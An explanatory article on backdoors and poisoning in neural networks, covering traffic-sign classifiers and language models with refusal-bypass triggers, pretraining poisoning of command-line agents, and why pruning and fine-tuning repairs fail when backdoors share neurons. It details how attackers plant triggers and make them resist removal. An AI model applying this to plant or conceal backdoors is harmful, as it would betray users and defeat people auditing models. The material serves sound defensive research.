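# Why backdoors in neural networks are hard to remove: shared neurons and the limits of interpretability

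## What a backdoor is and what it takes to remove one

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger may be a pattern in an image, a word in a prompt or some other condition that an attacker chose. On all other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing seldom exposes the backdoor. Some researchers say "trojan" instead of "backdoor". Early experiments, in 2017, dealt with image classifiers. Later work also covers language models, including those that write and run code on a user's computer.

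Backdoors are fairly easy to plant but hard to remove. A common explanation is that nobody can read how a network reaches its decisions, and that the neurons carrying the backdoor also contribute to the model's normal behavior, so removing them damages the model. Whether this is right depends on how networks store what they learn and on what information and tools are available to the person repairing the model.

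### A traffic-sign classifier that misreads a sticky note

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the textbook example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They started with a system that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of stop signs, relabelled those pictures as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on them together with the originals. Planting a backdoor through altered training examples is called poisoning.

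The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a customer who checked only the average would have accepted it. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% and accuracy on warning signs rose, but two networks trained without a backdoor might also differ in this way. Gu and colleagues then stuck a Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

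Two measurements from this experiment recur throughout the field. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, here 90.3%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, here 89.3%. An attacker wants both to be high, while someone removing the backdoor tries to lower the attack success rate and keep clean accuracy the same.

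Language models can have the same kind of hidden rule. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained roughly 800 backdoored language models to test defences on. Some of them refuse a harmful request but comply when "pls" is added to it. Other triggers, such as Gen-Z slang or any discussion of a certain public figure, have no fixed wording. The training data for the "pls" backdoor also included the same harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, which keeps the bad behaviour tied to the trigger.

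Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, define a backdoor as a hidden pattern trained into a network that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if a specific trigger is present. The "only if" is an idealisation, since Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes backdoors that also respond to partial or garbled versions of their triggers. Wang and colleagues also distinguish backdoors, which an attacker puts into the model itself, from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model nobody has tampered with. A trigger works on almost any image, whereas an adversarial alteration typically works on one, but this difference is less reliable because some adversarial alterations also work across many images. Finding a patch that fools a model therefore does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

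### What a network is made of

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer *i* this is

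a_i = φ(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} is the list of activations from the layer before, w_i the table of weights, b_i the biases and φ the function. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when it is zero. More loosely, a dormant neuron is one that stays at or near zero on ordinary inputs.

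In image networks, "neuron" usually means a filter, which is a small block of weights that slides across the picture and responds wherever a certain pattern appears. The filter's output is called a channel. The last convolutional layer of the sign classifier has 256 filters, none labeled with the pattern it detects, and each contains 384 × 3 × 3 = 3,456 weights.

A few such numbers can create a backdoor. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when a sign has yellow on it and another outputs 1 when there is a small square. A detector neuron gives each of them a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1.5. Yellow or a square alone yields −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, while both together yield 0.5. A large weight from the detector to the answer "speed limit" completes the backdoor. Because the detector does nothing else, a repairer could remove it without affecting the network's other behavior.

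Training could equally have produced a network without the detector. The yellow neuron and the square neuron could each moderately raise the score for "speed limit", changing the classification only when both are active. Removing the yellow neuron would still break the backdoor, but the classifier may also need that neuron to recognise American warning signs, which are yellow. A neuron that both the backdoor and normal behaviour depend on is called a shared neuron. Researchers call it entanglement when many neurons are shared.

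Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. Attention heads move information between tokens and so determine which earlier words influence the next one. A trigger at the start of a prompt can therefore affect an answer many words later. MLP layers are ordinary layers of neurons that work on each token separately. They often use a smoother function than ReLU, so their neurons seldom output exactly zero.

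Training compares the network's answers with the desired ones, expresses the error as a single number, the loss, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it. Learning a poisoned example lowers the loss in the same way as learning a clean one. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset. Pruning permanently switches neurons off by setting their weights to zero, while ablation temporarily switches off part of a model to see what depends on it.

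### What the repairer has and lacks

The person trying to remove a backdoor has usually downloaded the model or paid someone else to train it. Wang and colleagues assume that this person has the trained network, some correctly labelled examples and enough computing power to test and modify the model. They set three tasks: decide whether there is a backdoor, identify its trigger, and make it ineffective. Discarding the model is not always an option, because the person may lack the original training data or have a task so unusual that no other supplier offers a model for it.

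Someone repairing a language model may know even less. Hughes and colleagues assume that the repairer has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data, trusted clean model for comparison or trigger, and cannot be certain that anything is wrong. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors Without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) assume that the repairer doesn't know the kind of misbehaviour either. These differences matter when comparing methods, since a repair that works when the trigger is known may be useless to someone who has never seen it.

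Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *MEDIC*, state the goal of a repair as two conditions. On clean inputs, the repaired model f should give nearly the same outputs as the suspect model f*, so the average of ‖f(x) − f*(x)‖² should be close to zero. On triggered inputs, f should avoid the attacker's chosen answer with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. A handful of clean examples is enough to estimate whether the repair meets the first condition, but checking the second requires triggered inputs, which the repairer doesn't have. Someone pruning a network can therefore measure how much clean accuracy falls as each neuron is removed, but can't measure how much of the backdoor remains, and so has no clear point at which to stop.

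Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe the resulting dilemma. Their report closes a multi-year programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. If the model was clean, the repair has cost accuracy for nothing. If it was not, some of the backdoor may survive. The programme's organisers planted the backdoors themselves and could therefore measure both effects, which they combined into a score called fidelity:

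fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR stands for attack success rate. For language models, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, replaces accuracy. Suppose a repair lowers the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 90% to 81%. Both factors are then 0.9, so fidelity is 0.81. A repair that eliminated the backdoor but cut accuracy to 72.9% would also have a fidelity of 0.81. The score therefore doesn't show how much accuracy was lost in exchange for weakening the backdoor, a trade-off that a hospital might weigh differently from the operator of a spam filter.

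### The comparison with ordinary software

A programmer could sabotage a program that reads road signs by adding a line of code that makes it answer "speed limit" whenever a sign has a yellow square on it. A reviewer who found the line could delete it without affecting the rest of the program. Real cases are messier but follow the same course. In October 2026 the security firm Phorion found a backdoor in an official extension that connects the coding assistant Claude Code to a code editor. In *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, Hall (2026) explains how the malicious code sets up remote access on a Mac, how the Windows and Linux versions differ, and where its author made mistakes. The marketplace withdrew the release. Skilled attackers hide such code well, and finding it can take a long time, but an analyst who has found it can read what it does and separate it from the rest of the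 program.

A language model consists of code and weights, and Microsoft treats tampering with each as a separate problem. Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware, which scanners can look for. A model with poisoned weights has learned a conditional instruction that exists only as values in large tables of numbers, so there is no malicious code to scan for.

An attacker able to redesign the sign classifier could add a second network that detects the yellow square and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues rule this out because the customer usually specifies the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of the layers. Reese and colleagues also set aside backdoors built into the architecture, reasoning that a buyer can fairly easily compare a delivered model with the published design. The attacker must therefore build the trigger detector into the existing layers by choosing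 the weights. The poisoned classifier has the same layers, neurons and connections as an honestly trained one and differs only in its weights.

### Three claims inside one explanation

The common explanation for why backdoors are hard to remove combines three claims: people cannot detect a backdoor, they cannot locate it, and they cannot remove it without harming the network. Each could be true while the others are false.

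Backdoors are hard to detect because nobody can try every input. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token triggers. The search is smaller when inexact versions of the trigger also set off the backdoor, as Microsoft observed, but someone repairing a model can't count on that. Detecting a backdoor need not involve understanding it, however, because a statistical test might flag a poisoned model without showing how the backdoor works.

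Locating a backdoor means finding the weights or neurons that produce it. An operator who has caught an attacker using a trigger can activate the backdoor but may not know where it is. Li and Kim argue that backdoors in language models trained to follow instructions are "deeply entangled" in the MLP layers rather than confined to a few removable parts.

Removing a backdoor harms a network's normal performance when the two depend on the same neurons. Xu and colleagues observe that a neuron in a poisoned model may be important for both clean and triggered inputs, so pruning it lowers accuracy. Reese and colleagues call removing a backdoor surgically, without damaging normal performance, an unsolved scientific problem. This difficulty could persist even in a network that people understood perfectly. In the made-up sign reader, everyone can see what the yellow neuron does, but removing it still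 spoils the reading of warning signs. Conversely, a backdoor in a network that nobody can interpret might occupy a few neurons of its own, and a crude rule such as "remove whatever stays at zero on clean inputs" would then eliminate it. If networks spread each concept over several neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, that may explain both why neurons are shared and why networks are hard to interpret, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

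### What lets a backdoor in and what lets it stay

An attacker needs control over some of the training data or over the weights to insert a backdoor, and the network needs enough capacity to learn the extra rule alongside its normal task. Liu and colleagues infer from the success of such attacks that the networks had "spare learning capacity". Gu and colleagues write that recognising some property of an input and treating that input specially is part of what neural networks are for. Wang and colleagues write that lack of transparency makes neural networks susceptible to backdoors, but this is doubtful as an account of how backdoors get in, because training on the altered stop signs would teach a network the same rule even if every neuron had a clear label.

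An attacker can plant a backdoor with little control over training. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train language models from scratch, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. When the trigger was present, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, which is consistent with the idea that capacity matters, although three sizes are weak evidence. An attacker with access to the weights may not need to train the model at all. Reese and colleagues describe a method called BadEdit that writes a backdoor directly into a language model using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that both poisoned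 datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause malicious code to run on users' machines.

Opacity mainly helps a backdoor after it is in the network, by letting the poisoned model pass inspection and leaving the repairer unsure what to change. It also indirectly helps backdoors get in. A buyer who could read the weights would reject the poisoned sign classifier, and an attacker who expected this might not bother to make it. Other things could also keep a backdoor in place. Shared neurons make it hard to remove without harming the network's other behavior, and further training on clean examples does not directly push the network to change a rule that those examples never trigger.

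## Backdoors in dormant neurons and backdoors in working neurons

*Fine-Pruning* developed both the idea that a backdoor sits in its own neurons and the idea that it sits in shared ones. Liu and colleagues disabled three backdoors by pruning idle neurons, then trained new versions of the same backdoors that pruning could not remove.

### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

The idea that a backdoor has its own neurons began with the traffic-sign classifiers of Gu and colleagues. They compared the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer on clean signs and on signs with a sticker. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not affect the rest. They found no first-layer filters dedicated to the sticker, although their handwritten-digit classifier did have first-layer filters dedicated to its trigger, a bright spot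 in one corner. They suggest that recognising a sticker on a road sign takes several layers because it can appear at many sizes and angles. A backdoor may therefore be easy to separate in one layer and not in another.

A difference in average activation shows that these neurons respond to the trigger, but not that they cause the wrong answer. In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues retrained the American classifier's final, fully connected layers to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might. They left the convolutional layers unchanged, so the same neurons still responded to the sticker. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. When they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before the retraining, accuracy fell to 68.3% and 45.1% respectively. Amplifying the neurons made the trigger more damaging, which is good evidence that they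 carry the backdoor. It also reduced accuracy on clean signs, so the neurons were probably at least slightly active on those signs too.

### Pruning the quietest neurons first

Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other networks and turned it into a repair. One network recognised the faces of 1,283 people, and its backdoor identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. Another recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern in the recording raised its answer by one, so that a three became a four. The last sorted traffic signs, and a Post-it note made it give either of the two wrong answers. Because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker in the traffic-sign case, Liu and colleagues calculated its attack success rate as

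ASR = 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs / accuracy on clean signs)

The repair requires only the network and some clean inputs. The defender runs the inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and prunes neurons in order, starting with the lowest average. Pruning stops when accuracy on clean inputs drops below a preset level. The detector neuron in the made-up sign reader would be pruned early because it outputs zero unless it receives both yellow and a square. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, reasoning that later layers represent features sparsely and that removing a neuron there has a larger effect.

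Pruning in this order has roughly three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next neurons respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so removing them lowers the attack success rate while clean accuracy holds. In the last phase, pruning removes neurons that the normal task uses, and clean accuracy begins to fall. The first phase was long in these networks, and the attack success rate did not collapse until 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. At that point the networks still classified clean inputs about as well as before. Most of the layer had been contributing little to either behaviour, which fits the paper's claim that backdoors use spare capacity.

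When Liu and colleagues stopped pruning at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Most of the remaining 35% probably came from the backdoor, but a sticker can cause a few mistakes without one. In earlier experiments by Gu and colleagues, a sign classifier trained without a backdoor had an accuracy of 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with the sticker, which is an attack success rate of about 9% by the formula above.

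Someone repairing a network usually has no triggered inputs to test with, so they have to trust that the backdoor fails before the 4% mark. It did here because the trigger neurons were barely active on clean inputs, so pruning reached them before the working neurons. If the trigger had used neurons that were highly active on clean inputs, pruning would have reached them last.

### When both behaviours use the same neurons

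Liu and colleagues then trained versions of all three networks that used the same neurons for the normal task and the backdoor. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, and both kinds of input activated the same remaining neurons. The neurons activated by both kinds of input made up about 3% of the layer in the sign network and 15% in the speech network. Clean accuracy was within three percentage points of the earlier versions, so a customer would have had little reason to suspect these models. The attack success rate was practically unchanged for faces and speech but fell from 99% to 90% for signs.

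Pruning no longer worked. In the face network, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% by the time the attack success rate dropped. Stopping at a 4% loss of clean accuracy would have left the backdoor intact. In the speech network, the two fell together, and pruning until the attack success rate reached 13%, the same level as before, reduced clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. The sign classifier lost clean accuracy while its backdoor remained effective.

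One neuron can serve both normal classification and the backdoor because ReLU has no upper limit, so the strength of an activation can carry information too. Suppose a neuron that detects straight edges outputs between 0 and 2 on ordinary signs, and the network adds half of that output to the score for "speed limit". The neuron then adds at most 1 to the score, but if the sticker drives its output to 10, it adds 5, which may outweigh everything else. Its average output on clean signs is about 1, so it looks like an ordinary working neuron to someone who ranks neurons by that average. Liu and colleagues point out that a trigger could also suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. If one neuron supplies most of the evidence for "stop", silencing it is enough to change the answer, and pruning it would cause the same error even without the sticker.

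Liu and colleagues deliberately produced sharing in these models, but it can also arise without that aim. Veldanda and Garg, who had also co-written *Fine-Pruning*, reported such a case in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020). The pair retrained the sunglasses backdoor with different settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of examples per step, and found a version in which the neurons that responded to the sunglasses also responded to clean faces. Because they searched a range of settings for a case where the assumption fails, their result does not show how common such cases are.

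### Why fine-tuning should reach shared neurons

If a repairer cannot cut shared neurons out, retraining them may be an alternative. Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on clean examples leaves dormant neurons as they are but changes working ones. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Take a ReLU neuron with inputs x and incoming weights w, and call its sum z = w · x + b and its output a. A weight v carries that output to a neuron in the next layer, whose own sum is u. For one training example with loss L, the gradients are

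∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) × s × x, where s is 1 if z > 0 and 0 if z < 0

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂u) × a

When z is negative, both s and a are zero, so that example corrects neither the incoming nor the outgoing weights. If z is negative on every clean example, fine-tuning on clean examples cannot correct these weights. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a study of how to make networks smaller, describes the same effect in inactive neurons, whose incoming weights receive zero or very small gradients, which makes it difficult for the neurons to recover. In the made-up sign reader, the detector's sum is −0.5 or lower on every clean sign, so fine-tuning on clean signs would leave its weights unchanged, and a sticker could still set it off.

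A shared neuron is active on at least some clean inputs, so its gradients can be nonzero and retraining can change its weights. Sharing should therefore hinder pruning and help retraining. Liu and colleagues combined the two in fine-pruning, which removes the dormant neurons and then fine-tunes the remaining network. Pruning should remove a backdoor in dormant neurons, and fine-tuning should at least change the weights that a backdoor in working neurons depends on. The procedure is also fast. Fine-tuning AlexNet, the network they used for speech, took less than an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

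However, this argument shows only that fine-tuning can change a shared neuron, not that the change will weaken the backdoor. The edge-detecting neuron outputs between 0 and 2 on clean signs, so clean examples contain no information about what should happen when it reaches 10. If the network already gives correct and confident answers on the clean examples, ∂L/∂a and ∂L/∂u are also close to zero, and even the weights of working neurons hardly change. The argument about dormant neurons is stronger but also incomplete, because their own weights may stay fixed while fine-tuning changes the earlier layers that feed them or the later layers that combine their output with that of other neurons.

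### The argument against the measurements

Liu and colleagues tried fine-tuning and fine-pruning on all six models. These were the attack success rates (the starting values differ by about a point from those they give for pruning alone):

| Network | Neurons the backdoor uses | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Dormant | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
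| Speech | Dormant | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Dormant | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

If the gradient argument is right, fine-tuning should barely affect dormant backdoors but weaken shared ones. The traffic sign results fit this well, with attack success rates after fine-tuning of 92% for the dormant backdoor and 42% for the shared one. The speech results slightly contradict it, at 44% and 52%. The face network contradicts it most, because fine-tuning alone cut its dormant backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%. Changes in earlier layers may have stopped the sunglasses from activating the trigger neurons, but the attack success rates can't show whether that happened.

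Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row, though not always for the reason given. In the shared speech model, pruning should remove only neurons that neither behaviour uses, so adding it to fine-tuning should make little difference. Yet the attack success rate was 52% after fine-tuning alone and 0% after fine-pruning. Liu and colleagues write that the two methods work equally well on shared backdoors, which is true for faces and roughly true for signs, but not for speech. They also write that an attacker who expects fine-tuning would do best with a dormant backdoor, but in their speech results the shared backdoor survived fine-tuning better.

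Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and fine-tuning alone raised it from 82.0% to 87.2% in the shared sign classifier. That increase suggests another explanation for the sign results. The network still misclassified many clean signs, so fine-tuning had larger errors to correct and may have changed the weights more, including those the backdoor relied on. The speech networks were already at about 99% and stayed there. The face results don't fit this explanation either, since fine-tuning removed the dormant backdoor from the face network without changing clean accuracy. Six models are too few to tell whether the explanation is right.

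### Later checks on the gradient argument

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured neurons' gradients during fine-tuning. They backdoored an 18-layer image classifier with a trigger made by blending a second image into the whole picture, then fine-tuned it for 100 passes over 5% of the clean training data. The attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. Early in the fine-tuning, they ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changed their activation, and computed the size of each neuron's gradient. If the dormant-neuron account were right, the neurons most affected by the trigger should have had much smaller gradients than the others. Instead, all the gradients were very small, with no clear difference between the neurons most and least affected. Zhu and colleagues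 attribute the small gradients to the network already fitting the clean examples well. Fine-tuning can therefore fail because it hardly changes any neurons, whether or not the backdoor uses dormant ones.

The sunglasses backdoor of Veldanda and Garg is also hard to reconcile with the idea that sharing neurons with normal behavior makes a backdoor easier to remove by retraining. The neurons it used were active on clean faces, so fine-tuning should have been able to change them, but fine-pruning only lowered the attack success rate from 99.98% to 95.97%. Fine-pruning brought the rate below 20% in one of the nine backdoored networks they tested.

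In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) varied the share of poisoned examples in the training data. Fine-tuning generally removed the backdoor when that share was 10% or more and failed when it was lower. With 1% poisoning and a simple patch as the trigger, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was still 99.83%. For one kind of trigger, they also plotted the activations that feed the final classifier. At 10% poisoning, the triggered images formed their own cluster, while at 1% they mixed with clean images of the attacker's chosen class. The plot shows whole patterns of activation, so it does not establish that individual neurons are shared. Still, the more entangled backdoor was harder to remove by fine-tuning, contrary to what one would expect from the 2018 argument.

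Liu and colleagues themselves recognised that fine-tuning might fail because the attacker chooses its starting weights. If nearby weights perform well on clean data but still contain the backdoor, fine-tuning may end there. They proposed first adding random noise to the weights, and noted that enough noise would amount to training from scratch. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) describes the same problem as a "backdoor region" that ordinary fine-tuning has difficulty leaving because it minimises only the error on clean data.

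The three networks of 2018 were convolutional, used ReLU and were small by today's standards, and their results are no longer a guide to what a repairer can achieve. Liu and colleagues warned that the method might not work on other designs, such as the recurrent networks then common in language processing. Researchers have since replaced average activation with other ways of choosing neurons to prune, and plain fine-tuning with retraining methods that move the weights further from where they started. Fine-pruning has a mixed record. Zhu and colleagues tested ten attacks and found that they succeeded 21.72% of the time on average after fine-pruning, compared with 38.81% after fine-tuning alone. But one attack, which leaves the labels of its poisoned examples correct, succeeded 78.72% of the time after fine-pruning and 10.76% after fine-tuning.

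Researchers are still testing whether a backdoor occupies a small, separable part of a network. In 2026 Hughes and colleagues pruned attention heads and MLP layers from backdoored language models, and found that this was true of backdoors that switch off refusals but not of those that make the tone of an answer negative.

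## How training puts a trigger into neurons that already do normal work

Liu and colleagues deliberately made a backdoor share neurons with the normal task. They pruned the idle neurons from a clean network, trained the backdoor into the neurons that remained, and then put the idle ones back with lower biases so that they would stay inactive. Ordinary training can lead to sharing without these steps, because it adjusts whichever neurons are active on a poisoned example, and many of those already do something else.

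### A three-neuron example

Take a classifier with three classes, F, G and T, and an attacker who wants every picture with a trigger to come out as T. Four inputs, each 0 or 1, describe a picture. The inputs f, g and k are the marks of the three classes, and t is the trigger. There are three hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(f + t)

h2 = ReLU(g + t)

h3 = ReLU(k)

The network computes a score for each class and answers with the highest:

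F = 10 h1

G = 10 h2

T = 20 (h1 + h2) + 100 h3 − 25

| Picture | h1, h2, h3 | Score F | Score G | Score T | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean F | 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | −5 | F |
| Clean G | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 10 | −5 | G |
| Clean T | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 75 | T |
| F with trigger | 2, 1, 0 | 20 | 10 | 35 | T |
| G with trigger | 1, 2, 0 | 10 | 20 | 35 | T |

The network classifies all three clean pictures correctly. On a clean F or G picture, one neuron adds 20 to the score for T, and the constant −25 more than cancels it. The trigger raises h1 + h2 from 1 to 3, which adds another 40 to the score for T and makes it the highest.

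Pruning h1 stops the backdoor. A triggered F picture then scores 0 for F, 10 for G and −5 for T, and a triggered G picture scores 0, 20 and 15. But the score for F is now zero on every picture, so the network can no longer recognise class F. A clean F picture scores zero for both F and G. Pruning h2 stops the network from recognising class G in the same way, while pruning h3 stops it from recognising class T and leaves the backdoor working. Ranking the neurons by average activation doesn't help either, because each averages one third if the three classes are equally common.

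If we keep all three neurons and set only the two weights from h1 and h2 to T to zero, the score for T becomes 100 h3 − 25. That is 75 on a clean T picture and −25 on any F or G picture, with or without the trigger. The network then classifies all five pictures in the table correctly. The backdoor and the normal task share the neurons, but only the backdoor needs these two weights, so anyone who can work out what the weights do can delete them without harming the normal task.

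This network is easy to read because its outputs have labels and only one layer of weights separates them from h1 and h2. In a deep network, most neurons feed other neurons that have no labels. Testing which weights the clean answers depend on would not single out the backdoor, because a large network has many weights that make no difference on a given set of clean pictures. The backdoor's weights may also do normal work. If pictures of class T carried the marks f and g together instead of k, only the two weights of 20 would identify them (T would score 15, and F and G 10 each). If those weights were then set to zero, the network could no longer recognize class T.

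### How gradient descent finds such weights

Suppose the network starts without the backdoor, so that T = 100 h3 − 25, and that h1 and h2 already respond to the trigger because it resembles the marks they detect. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities. With the standard loss, the gradient for the weight v from a neuron h to the score for T is

∂L/∂v = (p − y) × h

where p is the probability that the network gives to T, and y is 1 if the example's label is T and 0 otherwise. A poisoned F picture has the mark f, the trigger and the label T. It produces activations of 2, 1 and 0, and p is practically zero, so the three gradients are −2, −1 and 0. Training moves each weight against its gradient. The weight from h1 to T goes up, the weight from h2 goes up half as much, and the weight from h3 stays where it is because h3 is inactive. A poisoned G picture has the same effect with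 h1 and h2 swapped, so equal numbers of both raise the two weights together.

If their common value is w, poisoned pictures come out as T when 3w − 25 is more than 20, which means w must be above 15. Clean F and G pictures stay correct while w − 25 is less than 10, which means w must be below 35. Any value between 15 and 35 satisfies both conditions, and the example uses 20. A real training run would adjust the other weights as well, but it would still tend to build on h1 and h2 because they are the neurons that the poisoned pictures activate.

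Fine-tuning on clean pictures would barely weaken the backdoor. At w = 20, the network gives a clean F picture a probability of about three in ten million of being T, and the gradient that would lower the weight from h1 is equally small. This fits the tiny gradients that Zhu and colleagues measured.

The same arithmetic can also produce a separate backdoor. If a fourth neuron responded only to the trigger, every poisoned picture would raise its weight to T, and no clean picture would ever lower it. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) analyses a small network of this kind, in which a third hidden neuron has a large weight on the trigger and a negative bias that keeps it off on clean inputs. Whether a real network's backdoor is shared or separate probably depends on which neurons respond to the trigger early in training. If the superposition hypothesis is right, neurons that respond only to the trigger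 will be scarcer.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) gives some evidence that neurons for the original class stay active. It argues that a poisoned network identifies features of the original class together with the trigger. In networks for handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the last hidden layer's activations on inputs labelled with the attacker's class formed two clusters, one for poisoned inputs and one for genuine members of the class. Similarly, the three-neuron network answers T for both a triggered F picture and a real T picture, but its activations are 2, 1, 0 for the triggered picture and 0, 0, 1 for the real one. A backdoor can therefore share neurons with the normal task and still be visible in the activations. The clusters do not prove that the original features contribute to the wrong answer, since those features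 could stay active while a separate trigger neuron decides it. The clusters also do not always appear, as Min and colleagues found when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

### Stronger activations and suppressed ones

On an F picture, the trigger doubles the output of h1 from 1 to 2. Liu and colleagues only suggested that a backdoor could use the strength of an activation as its signal, but later measurements are consistent with the idea. *UNIT* (2024) examined the 1% of neurons in a network's twelfth layer that mattered most to its answers on poisoned inputs, and compared their activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned inputs. The activations were much larger on the poisoned inputs in backdoored networks, but similar on both sets in a clean network. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that a trigger shifts the activations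 of different pictures in a similar direction, and that there is almost no shift in a clean classifier. *BadActs* (2024) describes such shifts in language models.

However, a neuron devoted to the trigger would also be more active on poisoned inputs. *UNIT* selected the neurons for its comparison by their importance on poisoned inputs, so some of them may do no normal work.

The three-neuron backdoor would work even without stronger activations. Suppose no neuron could output more than 1, the highest value any of them reaches on clean pictures. A triggered F picture would still activate h1 and h2 together, which no clean picture does, and T would score highest, with 15 against 10 for each of the others. Someone who inspected one neuron at a time would find every activation within its normal range.

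A trigger can also work by suppressing normal neurons. In a language model, it might silence a neuron that responds to harmful requests and makes refusal more likely. Pruning that neuron would make the model comply with those requests even without the trigger, so anyone repairing the model has to cut the connection from the trigger to the neuron instead.

Two studies of language models are consistent with suppression. According to *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a trigger earlier in a conversation weakens the internal signal that normally accompanies a refusal, even when the user's question is identical. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that harmful prompts with a trigger resemble other harmful prompts in the first layer but are closer to harmless ones by layer 31. Neither result shows that suppression causes the model to comply,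 because a model about to comply will probably show a weak refusal signal in its last layers whatever the cause. Restoring the signal and checking whether the refusals return would give better evidence.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

An attacker can also add the trigger only to pictures that really belong to class T and leave their labels alone, so anyone who checks the labels will find nothing wrong. But this makes the trigger harder to teach. In the three-neuron network before poisoning, a T picture with the trigger already scores 75 for T and 10 for each of the other classes. The probability p is practically 1, so the gradient is almost zero and the network learns almost nothing about the trigger.

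The attack therefore needs examples whose ordinary features do not already determine the answer. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier attacks distorted the poisoned images to make the trigger easier to learn than the features of the class. The images usually keep enough of those features to look right to a person. The trigger then becomes further evidence for T alongside the remaining features, and training strengthens neurons that respond to either.

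Riaño and colleagues tested pruning on a correct-label backdoor in spiking neural networks, using two network designs and three datasets. Neurons in these networks add up incoming signals over time and send a pulse when the total passes a threshold. The trigger was a change in the timing of the input. The researchers ranked the neurons in the layer before the output by how often they fired on 2,000 clean examples, then pruned them one by one, starting with those that fired least, until clean accuracy dropped by four percentage points.

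In three of the six combinations, the attack success rate did not change. In the others, it fell by an average of 12, 25 and 28 percentage points over three training runs, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points, so these falls may be largely due to chance. The test covered only pruning, not the fine-tuning that follows it in fine-pruning.

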